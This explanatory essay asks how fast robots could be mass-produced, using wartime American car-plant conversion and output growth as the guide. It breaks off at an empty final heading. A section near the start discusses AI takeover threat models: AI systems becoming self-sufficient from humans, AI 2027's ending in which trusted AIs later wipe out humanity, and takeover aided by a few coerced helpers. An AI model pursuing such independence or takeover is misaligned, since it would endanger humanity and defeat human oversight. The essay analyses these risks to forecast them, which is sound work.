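# Wartime factory conversion as a guide to how fast robots could be built

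## What is the argument from wartime factories to robots?

During the Second World War, the United States and many other countries converted civilian industries to military production. Carmakers began to make aircraft and tanks, and weapons output multiplied within a few years. Several writers on artificial intelligence cite this as a precedent for robots. They argue that if AI systems became good enough to run machines that do most manual work, the car industry could be converted to build robots, so the world would not have to wait decades for a robot industry to grow from nothing. They mostly have in mind humanoid robots, which have a roughly human body plan and can work in places and with tools made for people, though the argument depends little on their shape.

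Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, gives a short version of the case, which he credits in large part to the researcher Carl Shulman. With one premise that other writers supply, it runs as follows:

1. In the Second World War, car plants switched to aircraft and tanks within a few years.
2. Robots use much the same kinds of parts as cars.
3. If robots could do most physical jobs, the demand for them would be enormous.
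4. So car plants could switch to robots about as fast as they once switched to weapons.

Todd covers the history in one sentence. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, adds a little more detail. It describes how the wartime economies converted car factories, redirected raw materials from consumer to military goods and rerouted their transport networks to match. In the scenario, something similar happens with robots, but faster, because AI systems far more capable than people manage the work.

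The premise about parts comes mainly from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the scenario's first author. In Luisa Rodriguez's summary of an interview with him, he pictures every car factory turning into a robot factory, because the two products have similar components. In the online discussion of Todd's essay, *How quickly could robots scale up*, he wrote that cars and humanoids both need batteries, chips, electric motors and sensors, that the tolerances seem similar, and that neither product needs a clean room or exotic materials. He was thinking of a minimal robot, fit for factory and building work, which might wear out after a year and spend much of its time plugged into a wall.

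A government at war places orders and can compel firms to fill them, whereas robot makers would be motivated by profit. Todd supposes that a robot able to replace a worker would at first sell at a margin of 90 to 99 per cent, though he grants that incentives and coordination were probably stronger in the war. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, leaves open how the two kinds of demand compare. The market for such robots could be far larger than any government's wartime orders, but no company can order a whole industry to change what it makes.

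The argument is conditional. Todd writes that today's robots barely have a toddler's dexterity, and he asks only what would happen to production if their dexterity improved.

### Why the speed matters for AI risk

AI systems depend on people to make their chips and to power and repair their data centres. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra proposed a milestone worth forecasting, the point at which a population of AI systems could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without human beings. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, thought it plausible within five to ten years.

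Cotra explained the link to catastrophe in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Their test is whether the machines would carry on if a plague killed everyone. The machines would have to keep the power plants going and repair whatever broke. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, refine it into silicon and etch the silicon into chips. Some researchers fear that an AI system with goals opposed to humanity's might drive people extinct. Cotra argues that such a system could hardly do so and survive while it still needed people for this work.

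*AI 2027* illustrates the same constraint. In its darker ending, AI systems have won most of the American government's trust by 2028, yet they leave humanity alive until 2030, when a robot economy has spread over much of the planet. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast automated industry might grow, makes the general point that many routes to an AI takeover involve new physical infrastructure under AI control, so faster industrial growth would, other things equal, make the danger arrive sooner.

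AI's dependence on people is a weaker protection against a takeover than it may sound, because the number of people needed can fall a long way before it reaches zero. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now do the work that sustains the world's AI systems. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers would be enough for a takeover, even before every job was automated. She would like someone to map the whole chain of production and track the number over time. Lee doubts that it could fall so low. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine, and the same goes for telephone poles and the crawl spaces under buildings. A robot may do 99 per cent of each task and still need a person on the spot for the rest.

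*The AI industrial explosion, part 5*, an essay in a series on growth after human-level AI, estimates the labour that an economy devoted to making more machines would need. More than half of the tasks either become unnecessary or could be done by a remote worker, since they are largely paperwork and coordination. Operating vehicles and cranes accounts for 6 per cent, and reading instruments or inspecting things for another 8. The remaining tasks, about a third of the total, require movement and manual dexterity. Half of this manual work takes place in factories, 32 per cent is outdoors, and 18 per cent is maintenance and repair, which the essay rates as particularly hard to automate because breakdowns follow no routine. On these figures, industry would need people mostly for this manual third, and how long it needed them would depend largely on the supply of capable robots.

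Lee points out that much of the knowledge in a chip factory is held by the people who tend particular machines. If they all vanished and left the textbooks behind, he thinks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, and a stock of robots would not by itself replace what those people knew. Cotra expects AI systems to learn it through training, since automating those jobs would be profitable, or to work it out by trial and error. She also takes seriously the possibility that AI systems could design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, in which case the output of car plants would hardly matter.

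### Fast and slow views of physical production

Todd estimates that converted car factories might reach very large robot output in under five years. *The AI industrial explosion, part 5* gives a similar timescale. It argues that making machines at scale "takes only a few years" once people know which ones to build, and that the open question is whether anyone would know.

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. He bases this on his reporting on robots that already worked. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour. They seemed useful and needed no breakthrough, and he wrote that they were on the verge of being everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still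 not everywhere. Lee suspects that some mixture of engineering for reliability, human labour for upkeep and thin margins has slowed their spread. The robotaxi company Waymo has self-driving technology that basically works, but it will also need years to build up its fleet and win regulators' approval.

In the discussion of Todd's essay, one reader asked more bluntly how anyone could convert that many car factories so quickly. The reader recalled that Elon Musk had trouble just persuading manufacturers to make car doors in an unusual shape.

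Cotra and Lee disagree about what holds robots back. Cotra leans towards software, because thousands of robot bodies already exist and better control would make them useful. On that view, factories could scale up a product they already know how to make. Lee thinks the bodies fall short too, especially in their hands and in how long they run before needing repair. He accepts that costs fall fairly predictably once production starts to double, but thinks nobody can predict when a robot will stop breaking down every week. Until then, he thinks buyers may prefer a simpler machine bolted to the floor, with a person to bring it parts. He said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would change his mind.

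### Conversion, new build, ramp-up and doubling time

Claims about the war often group together conversions and new builds, which took different lengths of time. *Conversion* means using an existing plant, its workforce or its machines to make a different product. A *new build* is a plant put up for the new product, even if a converted firm runs it. Ford's Willow Run factory was a new build run by a car maker. By mid-1944 it was producing one B-24 bomber an hour, according to Trainor's *How Ford's Willow Run Assembly Plant Helped Win World War II*. The phrase "car companies switched to aircraft" covers both cases. The robot argument relies on conversion in particular, because car plants are appealing as places to build robots only if they can be reused. A new build is evidence of how fast an experienced manufacturer can erect a factory and fill it.

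*Ramp-up* is the period between a plant's first finished unit and its full rate of output. If a plant takes one year to retool and two more to reach that rate, historians could fairly say the switch took either one year or three, depending on whether they count ramp-up.

The *doubling time* is the time in which output per month or per year doubles. If output grows by a factor *R* over a time *t*, then

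doubling time = *t* ÷ log₂ *R*

where log₂ *R* is the number of doublings contained in the growth. Take output that grows tenfold in a year. Ten is a little more than three doublings (2 × 2 × 2 = 8), or 3.32 to be exact, and 12 months divided by 3.32 gives 3.6 months. Output that grows fourfold in a year doubles every six months.

Industries of very different sizes can have the same doubling time. A workshop that goes from ten robots a year to a hundred can double as fast as an industry that goes from a million to ten million, though the industry needs far more additional steel, machinery and labour. Denain and Rivière make this point about humanoids, whose output has lately doubled about every six months. That pace is much easier to keep up from a few hundred units to a few thousand, they argue, than from 500,000 to a million.

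### Robots made and robots in service

Forecasts also differ in what they count. Todd's figures are for robots made per year. Forethought defines its doubling time by the number of robots in the world, and Lee's figures of 100 million or a billion are for robots in use. The number in use depends on both how many are made each year and how long each one lasts.

Todd assumes that each robot works around the clock for three years before wearing out. If output is constant, the number in service levels off at three times the yearly output. If output doubles every year, most robots are new, and the number in service at the end of a year is only 1.75 times that year's output (1 + ½ + ¼). If robots wear out after one year, as Kokotajlo allows for his minimal version, the number in service never exceeds one year's output, and a factory that stops growing only replaces worn-out robots. Even three years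 may be optimistic. One reader of Todd's essay calculated that a car driven for 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in that time and probably go through two engines and three transmissions.

When AI systems could do without people depends on the number of robots in use, since only those robots can do work such as mining. By this measure, Todd's estimate is also further from Lee's than "five years against ten or twenty" suggests, because a world that made a billion robots a year would pass Lee's upper figure of a billion in use within twelve months.

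### Two ways to use the precedent

Writers use one of two methods to estimate robot production from the wartime record. The *capacity method* starts from the size of the industry that would be converted. Todd takes the total weight of the cars the world makes in a year, assumes that converted plants could make half that weight in robots, and divides by the weight of one robot. The result is the maximum annual output of the existing plants once conversion and ramp-up were over. The timing comes from a separate judgement that the changeover would take about as long as it did in the war.

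The *growth-rate method* starts from the number of robots that factories make today and projects it forward at a yearly growth rate taken from history. Kokotajlo's comment on Todd's essay uses this method, as does half of Denain and Rivière's study, which then checks the result against factory building times and the supply of components. The calculation itself produces the dates, but it sets no upper limit on production, so it can't show when the growth has to stop.

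The two methods can give very different answers, and the growth-rate method's answer can also vary widely with the assumed pace. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion a year means multiplying output by 100,000, or doubling it 16.6 times. At the tenfold yearly growth in the worked example, this takes five years, close to the upper end of Todd's capacity estimate. If output doubles once a year, it takes about 17 years.

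Each method also relies on a different part of the wartime record. An estimate from capacity depends on how long a car plant took to convert and how much of its equipment could be used for the new product. An estimate from growth rates depends equally on the doubling time of war output and how many years the doubling continued. Five years of tenfold growth is a much stronger assumption than one year, and Todd noted in a reply to Kokotajlo that the wartime factories did not quite achieve it.

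## How did American car plants turn to war production, and how long did it take?

The American car industry's turn to war production took more than four years, counted from the government's first call for mass production of aircraft, in May 1940, to the peak of the industry's aircraft engine output, in August 1944. Car makers began taking war contracts in 1940. Civilian car production stopped at the end of January 1942, and by June the industry had finished the major part of its conversion, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Some of the car makers' largest war plants were still under construction that year.

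### From the aircraft target to the last civilian car

On 16 May 1940, six days after Germany invaded France, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 military aircraft. Accounts differ on whether he meant a total or a yearly rate. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023), a study of productivity in wartime aircraft plants, gives the figure as a total for the war. The official history treats it as a yearly rate, and planners did work towards a capacity of 50,000 a year. The aircraft industry could then make at most 15,000 a year and still built them largely by hand.

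Roosevelt turned to William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, to organise production. Knudsen joined the National Defense Advisory Commission, which planned the industrial build-up. He did not start by converting car plants. When a reporter asked him that summer why he didn't use them to build aircraft, he replied that the country would gain "nothing but floor space", because car engines differed in size from aircraft engines and needed different tooling. Time's *Production*, which reported the exchange, also quoted him as saying that tools should come first, then parts, then aircraft.

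Neither the aircraft industry nor the car industry wanted car makers to build aircraft. Aircraft companies were afraid of creating competitors that would remain after the war. Car companies were enjoying their best sales since 1929 and expected aircraft to bring more trouble and less profit than cars.

Even the aircraft companies were slow to sign contracts. In June 1940 Congress lowered the profit it allowed on these contracts from 12 to 8 per cent of cost, and manufacturers refused to sign. They also wanted to write off new factories against tax in five years instead of the 16 to 20 that existing rules required. By August, seven weeks after Congress had voted the money for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for 33 of them. Congress met most of the industry's demands in October. The government already had the power to seize a plant if its owner refused to agree to a contract,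 but Time reported that officials were inclined to keep that power as a threat because they thought willing firms would produce more.

The car makers' first aircraft work was building engines, which were closer to their usual product than airframes (aircraft without their engines). Ford refused to build the Rolls-Royce Merlin because some of the engines would go to Britain. Packard took the job, using an unused plant in Detroit. Ford then agreed to make Pratt & Whitney engines in a new factory next to its River Rouge works, so neither of these early contracts converted a plant that was making cars.

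In October 1940 Knudsen asked the industry for parts for 12,000 bombers, and the plan was for each company to use the buildings and tools it already had. But General Motors, Ford and Chrysler insisted on new facilities, which annoyed the Air Corps general in charge of procurement, who could see idle machines at smaller firms such as Willys-Overland. By the winter it was clear that no car company would give up its place in the market by converting its own plants unless all its rivals did the same, so the government felt obliged to provide new plants.

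The government began to restrict car production in 1941, mainly to save materials. In 1939 the industry had used 18 per cent of the country's steel and half of its rubber. In May 1941 the Office of Production Management, a defence agency, ordered a 20 per cent cut for the model year starting in August. Because officials would measure the cut against the previous twelve months, the car makers used the time before August to stockpile steel and build more cars than before. In August the two sides agreed on a deeper cut of 43.4 per cent over the year. Knudsen hesitated to go further because the armed services had not yet placed enough orders to employ the workers who would lose their jobs if car production stopped suddenly.

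Conversion had hardly begun by the time of Pearl Harbor. In 1941 the industry's munitions output was worth a quarter as much as its cars and trucks, and more than half of that output was motor vehicles and parts, which the plants could make with little or no change. None of the new combat aircraft plants that the government had authorised since June 1940 had yet produced an aircraft.

In early January 1942 Leon Henderson, the federal price administrator, ordered an end to civilian car and truck production from 1 February, and the short notice surprised the industry, according to Defense Media Network's *Automobile Factories Switched to War Production as America Entered World War II*. The armed forces then competed to place contracts. By June the car makers held $15 billion of munitions orders, over a third of them for aircraft, and had about 66 per cent of their machine tools on war work.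 People usually mean this period when they speak of the conversion of Detroit. It took about five months, but it followed 20 months of planning and building, and many of the extensions and new plants it relied on were not yet finished.

### The Reuther plan

As early as December 1940, Walter Reuther, a leader of the United Automobile Workers, proposed converting existing car plants to build 500 fighter aircraft a day without making fewer cars. In a radio speech, he argued that the industry used only half of its capacity over the year and that the other half could be adapted to aircraft (Reuther, 1940, *Speeches; Aircraft Production*). The industry's tool and die makers, who turn engineers' drawings into production equipment, were also partly idle. He wanted the companies to pool their machine tools under a board that would include representatives of labour. The union federation that backed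 him promised full output of about 150,000 planes a year after six months' preparation (Auckland Star, 1940).

That would have been over one and a half times the number of military planes of all kinds the country made in 1944. Defence officials quickly raised doubts that the industry could find the machine tools or the aluminium, and pointed out that the government had already earmarked car plants for other work, according to the Auckland Star's *Plan Too Ambitious?* (1941). Car makers called the plan technically unsound and disliked the idea of sharing management with a union. The government dropped it by the end of January 1941.

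The official history also objects to the plan on military grounds, because the Air Corps was short of bombers and could get enough fighters elsewhere. Reuther said that his plan could be adapted to bombers, but few people noticed once he had mentioned 500 fighters a day. He had also assumed that the services could choose one design and stop changing it, but combat kept changing what pilots needed. The history concludes that freezing the fighter designs of 1940 for production on his scale might have been disastrous.

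The car companies were wrong to claim that only 10 or 15 per cent of their machine tools could be used for munitions. Labour leaders and the machine-tool industry had put the share at 50 per cent, and by June 1942, 66 per cent were in use. According to the history, this suggests that the companies had played down what they could do. They had a motive, since a high estimate would have strengthened the case for cutting car production.

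The 66 per cent figure covers all war work, including the army trucks that car plants could build almost unchanged, so it does not show that two-thirds of a car plant's machines could make aircraft. An article preserved in the archive file *Debate; Reuther Plan* calls the figure of 500 planes a day ridiculous, because some of the machine tools and skills essential to aircraft did not exist in Detroit in late 1940. Reuther probably judged the amount of usable equipment correctly but underestimated how long it would take to turn out finished aircraft. In March 1942, after the plan had lapsed, he and Charles Wilson, who had succeeded Knudsen at General Motors, were still disputing in public whether the industry had converted as fast as it could, according to a newspaper report in *Debate; Reuther Plan* (1942).

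### What the car makers could reuse

The car industry's most useful contribution was its people. The aircraft companies were small before the war. The five leading airframe firms averaged 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 and over 100,000 five years later. *The Production Record*, the next chapter of the official history, cites a study finding that the time these firms took to recruit managers and form them into working teams was one of the main limits on the expansion. Car companies already had managers and engineers experienced in running very large plants. They also had toolmakers and many suppliers, and more than 700 firms sent parts to Chrysler's tank plant.

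Carmakers could reuse their buildings for some war products. Chrysler, Hudson and the Fisher Body division of General Motors refitted existing plants to make bomber parts. But in October 1940 the Air Corps judged that car factories lacked the floor space and clearances to assemble whole aircraft unless their owners altered them extensively.

Production equipment was the hardest thing to carry over. Car plants cut and shaped metal with machine tools, which include powered lathes, grinders, milling machines and presses. A general-purpose lathe can make many kinds of part, but mass production depends on special machines built for one operation on one part. It also depends on dies, the shaped blocks that press sheet metal into a particular form, so a die for a car's bonnet can't be used to make an aircraft wing. The machines on a production line are arranged in the order that one product needs,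 so the layout has to change too.

New weapons needed new tools, which toolmakers had to deliver before a factory could produce the weapons. The number of parts increased the need for tools. According to the wartime booklet *Production Goes to War*, a bomber had more than 30,000 different parts, and its engines alone contained 8,000 pieces of metal, each of which had to go through a machine tool. Chrysler's tank plant needed over 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 specialised jigs and fixtures, which hold a part in place while someone works on it. K. T. Keller, Chrysler's president, said after the war that the plant never had all the machine tools its schedules called for.

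A new aircraft-engine plant took an average of 23 months to build and bring to full operation. Converting a car-engine plant to aircraft engines took about the same time, because the special machinery took roughly as long to make as a factory took to build. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* concludes that conversion was usually quicker than new construction when all kinds of plant are counted, but it gives no average for plants other than engine plants.

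Machine tools were the first bottleneck, but the shortage didn't last. Planners noticed surpluses as early as 1942, and by mid-1943 these were substantial. By then, many plants had more equipment than they could use, because they lacked the workers, materials or management to run it.

Car makers also needed tools to convert back. Late in the war, Wilson estimated that by the following January General Motors would have only 17 per cent of the machine tools it needed to make cars at half its prewar rate, according to Time's *Autos*. Firms had moved much of their own equipment out to make room for government machines. General Motors wanted help with reconversion, and the car makers did return to making cars quickly, but the estimate still suggests that little of a car line remained in place once a plant had changed over.

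### Willow Run, the Detroit tank arsenal and Eastern Aircraft

Chrysler's tank plant was the faster of the two best-known new plants to be built. Chrysler had idle space in its factories but preferred to keep it for cars, and Knudsen thought mass-producing tanks required a single dedicated building. *Enough and On Time* (Bos and Talbot, 2001) describes how the company's engineers went to an army arsenal in Illinois to see a tank for the first time, took the blueprints home and built a full-size wooden model in four and a half weeks.

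The army signed the contract on 15 August 1940, and work on the site, a stretch of farmland north of Detroit, began on 11 September. By then the army had decided that the tank on the blueprints was obsolete, so the engineers had to develop the larger M3 while the plant was being built. Workers moved machinery in before the last wall was finished, and a locomotive heated the plant for several weeks. The first tank ran on 11 April 1941, eight months after the contract. The plant shipped its 500th in early December and switched to the M4 Sherman in July 1942 without stopping the line. Monthly output peaked at 907 tanks in December 1942, but averaged 551 in 1943, the plant's best full year.

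Willow Run was a much larger undertaking. Under the plan of late 1940, Ford would make 100 sets of parts a month for the B-24, a four-engined bomber designed by Consolidated Aircraft, and other companies would assemble them. In 1941 the government raised this to 150 sets and 200 complete aircraft a month. The only available date for Ford's first contract, five weeks before construction started on 18 April 1941, comes from a hobby site, Airplanes Online's *B-24 Liberator Willow Run Assembly Plant*. Parts of the plant were working by September 1941. The first bomber flew on 15 May 1942, according to Business Insider, and deliveries to the army began that September. Output peaked at 428 aircraft in August 1944.

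The table gives the months for each stage and the official history's averages for the aircraft programme. The times for the two named plants run from contract to peak month, while the averages for new plants run from the start of construction to full operation. Construction at both named plants began about a month after the contract, so the different starting points make little difference.

| Plant | Type | Start to first unit | First unit to peak or full output | Total months |
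|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit tank arsenal | New build | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Willow Run | New build | 14 (18 to first delivery) | 27 (23 from first delivery) | 41 |
| Average aircraft assembly plant | New build | 18 | 13 | 31 |
| Average aircraft-engine plant | New build | not given | not given | 23 |
| Car-engine plants making aircraft engines | Conversion | not given | not given | about 23 |
| Aircraft plants changing to another type of plane | Conversion | not given | not given | 28 |

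In both of the named plants, ramp-up took longer than all the earlier stages combined. Ford's Willow Run plant delivered its first bomber on about the average schedule for an assembly plant, then needed almost two more years to reach its peak, partly because of its size and changing targets. A plant can reach full operation before its best month, so comparing Willow Run's time to peak with the average time to full operation makes Ford look somewhat slower than it was.

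Ford did have difficulties, though. It had set up a complete assembly line from the beginning, like a car plant's, while other aircraft makers moved towards mass production by stages. Such lines work best when the product stays the same, but the army kept changing the B-24. Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war production, inspected the plant. When Edsel Ford, the company's president, explained the trouble with design changes, Truman replied in effect that he wanted bombers, not excuses, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a museum account. The army eventually let factories across the industry build a standard model and sent finished aircraft to separate modification centres. The first opened in January 1942.

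The plant also had trouble finding and keeping workers. It stood on farmland near Ypsilanti, and its workforce grew to more than 42,000 people, many of whom came in by bus. Absenteeism and turnover were common problems at aircraft plants. Ilzetzki found that managers facing heavy demand worked to improve conditions and morale, and that when orders rose, hours lost to absenteeism rose less at plants already working long hours than at plants with shorter hours.

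By September 1943, a year after its first delivery, Willow Run was so far behind schedule that the army's Materiel Command suggested the government take over its management. The War Department decided against this and put strong pressure on Ford instead. Charles Sorensen, the Ford executive who planned the plant, later claimed that it "came through on schedule" (quoted in Strategos' *Willow Run*), but the army's records do not support his claim.

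Some popular production figures also need explaining. The rate of one bomber an hour, or one every 63 minutes in The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant Manual, 1943-1944*, can only refer to working hours. At that pace, the 428 aircraft built in August 1944 would have taken about 449 hours, but the month had 744, so on average a bomber left the plant every hour and three-quarters. The usual total of 8,685 bombers, given in The Henry Ford's *B-24 Bomber in Flight, Willow Run Bomber Plant, 1944*, includes kits assembled in Texas and Oklahoma. The army counted 6,791 complete aircraft and 1,893 kits, so more than a fifth of the total left Michigan as kits. In 1940 Henry Ford had announced that he could build 1,000 aircraft a day, but his plant averaged 14 a day in its best month. Still, by 1944 Willow Run made a greater weight of airframes than any other plant in the country, and its output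 in its best month was half that of the entire German aircraft industry in its best month.

General Motors' Eastern Aircraft Division is a closer precedent for converting car plants to build robots. It built single-engined carrier planes for the Navy, under licence, in converted General Motors plants at Linden and Trenton in New Jersey. Apart from Ford, it was the only newcomer to the aircraft industry that assembled complete planes on a large scale. Its success shows that the Air Corps' doubts about assembling aircraft in existing plants did not apply to every kind of plane. The Army Air Forces history gives no dates for the division's contracts, first aircraft or peak output, so its conversion time cannot be compared with Willow Run's. The best available measure of how long a car plant took to convert completely is the 23 months for engine plants, which had the advantage that their old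 and new products were relatively similar.

### Who paid, and how much was new

The government paid for most of the conversion. Between 1940 and 1945 the United States invested $3.84 billion in aircraft plants, and 89 per cent of this was public money. The funding came mainly through the Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency that typically built a factory and leased it to a company to run. The army paid the full $21 million cost of the Detroit tank arsenal, which Chrysler operated for $33,500 per tank, so Chrysler did not risk owning an unwanted tank factory after the war. The government also financed Willow Run. General Motors received $501 million for aircraft facilities, more than any aircraft company.

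The companies also faced limited risk in production. Most aircraft contracts reimbursed a firm's audited costs and added a fixed fee per plane, as Ilzetzki describes. Private money mattered more at the beginning, when British and French orders paid for much of the first expansion. It was soon too little, because companies and banks did not want to pay for capacity that might have no use in peacetime.

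Most of the growth in aircraft capacity and output came from plants or extensions built after 1939. Floor space in airframe, engine and propeller plants rose from 13 million square feet at the start of 1940 to 175 million at the end of 1943. Established aircraft companies ran most of the new facilities. Twelve of their prewar factories, greatly enlarged, made over half of all airframes by weight up to 1944, and new assembly plants made more than 35 per cent. Car makers built well over half of all wartime aircraft engines, but most engines also came from new plants. Car makers worked on airframes mainly as suppliers. Subcontractors, nearly all of them car companies by the official history's estimate, made about 30 per cent of total airframe weight.

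Machinery and equipment accounted for 61 per cent of the factory spending that the army's air arm oversaw, and constructing and altering buildings accounted for 35 per cent. A car company that kept its old building could therefore avoid only the smaller expense, and it still had to wait for machines. Companies most often converted existing plants when the new product closely resembled a car or the plant made only parts. For complete bombers and tanks, and for most aircraft engines, the car industry mainly supplied people and methods to factories that had not existed in 1939.

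## How fast did war output double, and when did the growth stop?

American weapons output grew fastest between 1940 and 1942, when it doubled every three to nine months, depending on the weapon. Growth then slowed. Total deliveries to the army levelled off at the end of 1943, and aircraft output peaked in the spring of 1944, about four years after Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes.

### Output year by year

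The table gives yearly output and the doubling time, in months, implied by growth from the year before. The aircraft figures come from *Aircraft and Equipment*, a collection of Army Air Forces statistics that also covers navy planes. The tank figures up to 1943 come from *U.S. arms production*, a page on a military history website. Its totals for 1942 and 1943 match those in *Procurement* (Crawford and Cook, 1952), a statistical history compiled for the army.

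| Year | Military aircraft | Doubling time | Airframe weight (million lb) | Doubling time | Tanks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | | 23.1 | | 331 | |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 7.1 | 81.4 | 6.6 | 4,052 | 3.3 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 9.3 | 275.8 | 6.8 | 24,997 | 4.6 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 14.3 | 654.2 | 9.6 | 29,497 | 50 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 76 | 961.1 | 21.6 | about 29,600 in 1944 and 1945 together | none |
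| 1945 (to August) | 45,377 | none | 520.7 | none | (included above) | none |

The last tank figure is the wartime total of 88,430, from *McNair Paper 50, Chapter 9*, minus the figures for the earlier years. American factories built about as many tanks in the last two years of the war as in 1943 alone. Merchant shipbuilding also rose through 1943 and then fell. Shipyards delivered roughly 1 million deadweight tons (a measure of carrying capacity) in 1941, 8 million in 1942, 19 million in 1943 and about 16 million in 1944.

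How much output grew depends on the starting year. Between 1940 and 1944, military aircraft output rose 16-fold by number and 42-fold by weight. *McNair Paper 50* gives a 1939 figure of 5,865 aircraft, which appears to include civil planes. From that figure, the number also rose about 16-fold by 1944. The total weight of aircraft built rose about 64-fold in those five years, which is six doublings, or one every ten months on average.

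Todd was roughly right that the wartime factories fell short of tenfold growth a year. Aircraft output never grew more than about three and a half times from one year to the next, even when measured by weight. Tank output grew 12-fold in 1941, but it started from 331 tanks, and its growth had almost stopped by 1943. Projecting robot output forward at the fastest wartime rate therefore means using a pace that lasted a year or two.

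### Why the number of aircraft understates the growth

The average airframe weighed about 3,800 pounds in 1940 and 10,100 in 1944. Trainers fell from 45 per cent of the planes built in 1940 to 8 per cent in 1944, while production of heavy bombers rose from 61 a year to more than 15,000. The airframe of a B-29, the largest bomber of the war, weighed about 48,000 pounds, as much as 19 of the 1944 trainers. Counting a B-29 and a trainer as one aircraft each therefore leaves out most of the extra work of building the bomber.

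The choice between counting aircraft and measuring their total weight matters most near the peak. From 1943 to 1944 the number of aircraft built rose by 12 per cent, but their total weight rose by 47 per cent. Judging by the number alone, growth would seem to have nearly ended a year earlier than it did.

Weight isn't a perfect measure either, because it somewhat overstates the growth in work done. Production shifted towards heavy bombers, which took fewer hours of work per pound than small fighters, judging by the hours in *The Production Record*. The same history shows that from 1940 to 1944 the total horsepower of aircraft engines rose 27-fold and the value of aircraft output rose 30-fold. Both lie between the 16-fold rise in the number of aircraft and the rise in weight, which the history puts at 45-fold, apparently because its figure includes spare parts.

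### When growth stopped, and why

Yearly totals don't show exactly when the expansion ended. By weight, monthly aircraft output rose about two and a half times between January 1943 and January 1944, then only 14 per cent more before peaking in May. Average monthly output in 1944 was only 2 per cent above January's, so nearly all the growth that the table shows for 1944 happened during 1943. The number of aircraft built each month peaked in March 1944, at 9,086.

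Growth in Army supplies as a whole slowed earlier. Crawford and Cook tracked the value of everything delivered to the War Department, including weapons, food and clothing. Deliveries grew by 52 per cent between the first and second quarters of 1942, a doubling time of five months. Growth fell to 4 per cent in the first quarter of 1943, then ran at 9 to 11 per cent a quarter for the rest of that year. Deliveries barely changed during 1944.

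Shortages of workers, materials and factory space caused much of the slowdown in 1943, according to Crawford and Cook. By 1944 materials and factories were largely sufficient, and several military programmes had stabilised or begun to shrink, according to *War Production in 1944* (1945), a report by the War Production Board, the agency that directed the war economy. Workers were still scarce, but mainly in certain skills and places.

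The aircraft industry could probably have made more. *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1944) reports that the industry met its schedules even as its workforce fell from about 2.1 million in late 1943 to about 1.8 million the following August. The government also cut aluminium production in 1944 for fear of a surplus. The armed forces had nearly all the aircraft they wanted, so the 1944 peak doesn't show how much American industry could have built.

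Orders for individual products could stop growing even sooner. Ford started making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached a peak of 400 a month by September. Output had dropped sharply by the following spring and never returned to its peak, according to data in the wartime cost study *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020). The study attributes the general rise and fall of war production to battlefield needs.

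Growth was hard to restart. In late 1944 the armed services raised their targets again, after German resistance proved stronger than expected. But earlier cuts, and the threat of more, had led workers to leave, and the War Production Board could not quickly bring them back. Aluminium sheet became so scarce in early 1945 that the army released 1,000 soldiers for 90 days to work in a plant in Tennessee.

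### Where the extra output came from

American government purchases rose from 9 per cent of GDP at the start of the war to 44 per cent in 1945, according to Ilzetzki. Aircraft purchases alone peaked at 10 per cent of prewar GDP. GDP grew far more slowly than weapons output. It rose by nearly 80 per cent between 1939 and 1944, a pace at which it would double in about six years. Weapons output could double in months because it started as a tiny part of the economy and took a growing share of its resources.

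*Public Spending as an Engine of Growth and Equality* (Mason and Bossie, 2020) cites a rough breakdown of this growth by the economic historian Hugh Rockoff. He attributes 20 of the 80 percentage points to more people in work, 20 to longer hours, 10 to workers moving into more productive industries, 10 to additional buildings and equipment, and 20 to higher productivity in general.

The armed forces added about 10 million people, while war factories and civilian government added a little over 3 million. About 5 million of these people had been unemployed, and another 8 million, many of them women, had been outside the labour force. Farming lost somewhat under a million workers, and private employment outside farming stayed about level. Ilzetzki judges that the economy was already close to full employment when the country entered the war in late 1941, before most of the rise in weapons output,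 so later growth depended more on people new to the labour force and on higher output per worker.

The aircraft industry shows a similar balance between extra workers and extra output per worker. From January 1941 to May 1944, the total weight of airframes accepted each month rose 26-fold. The monthly weight per employee rose about 4.6-fold, from 21 to 96 pounds, so the workforce behind these figures must have grown about 5.7-fold. Longer working hours explain part of the gain per employee in 1941, but *The Production Record* treats the later gains as real increases in hourly output.

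Civilians gave up little compared with the size of the war effort. Mason and Bossie calculate that military production rose by about 80 per cent of prewar GDP between 1940 and 1944, while civilian production fell by about 10 per cent of prewar GDP. Nearly all of that fall was in investment and non-military government output. They find that consumer spending, adjusted for inflation, was 10 per cent higher in 1945 than in 1941.

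Mason and Bossie use the war to argue for large public spending on health and climate, and their consumption figure depends on wartime price data that they admit are uncertain. Even if total consumption was stable, there could still be large losses of particular goods, such as new cars, which households could not buy. Converting the car industry to robots would cause the same shortage unless new capacity were built to meet the demand for robots.

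### The dispute over feasible targets

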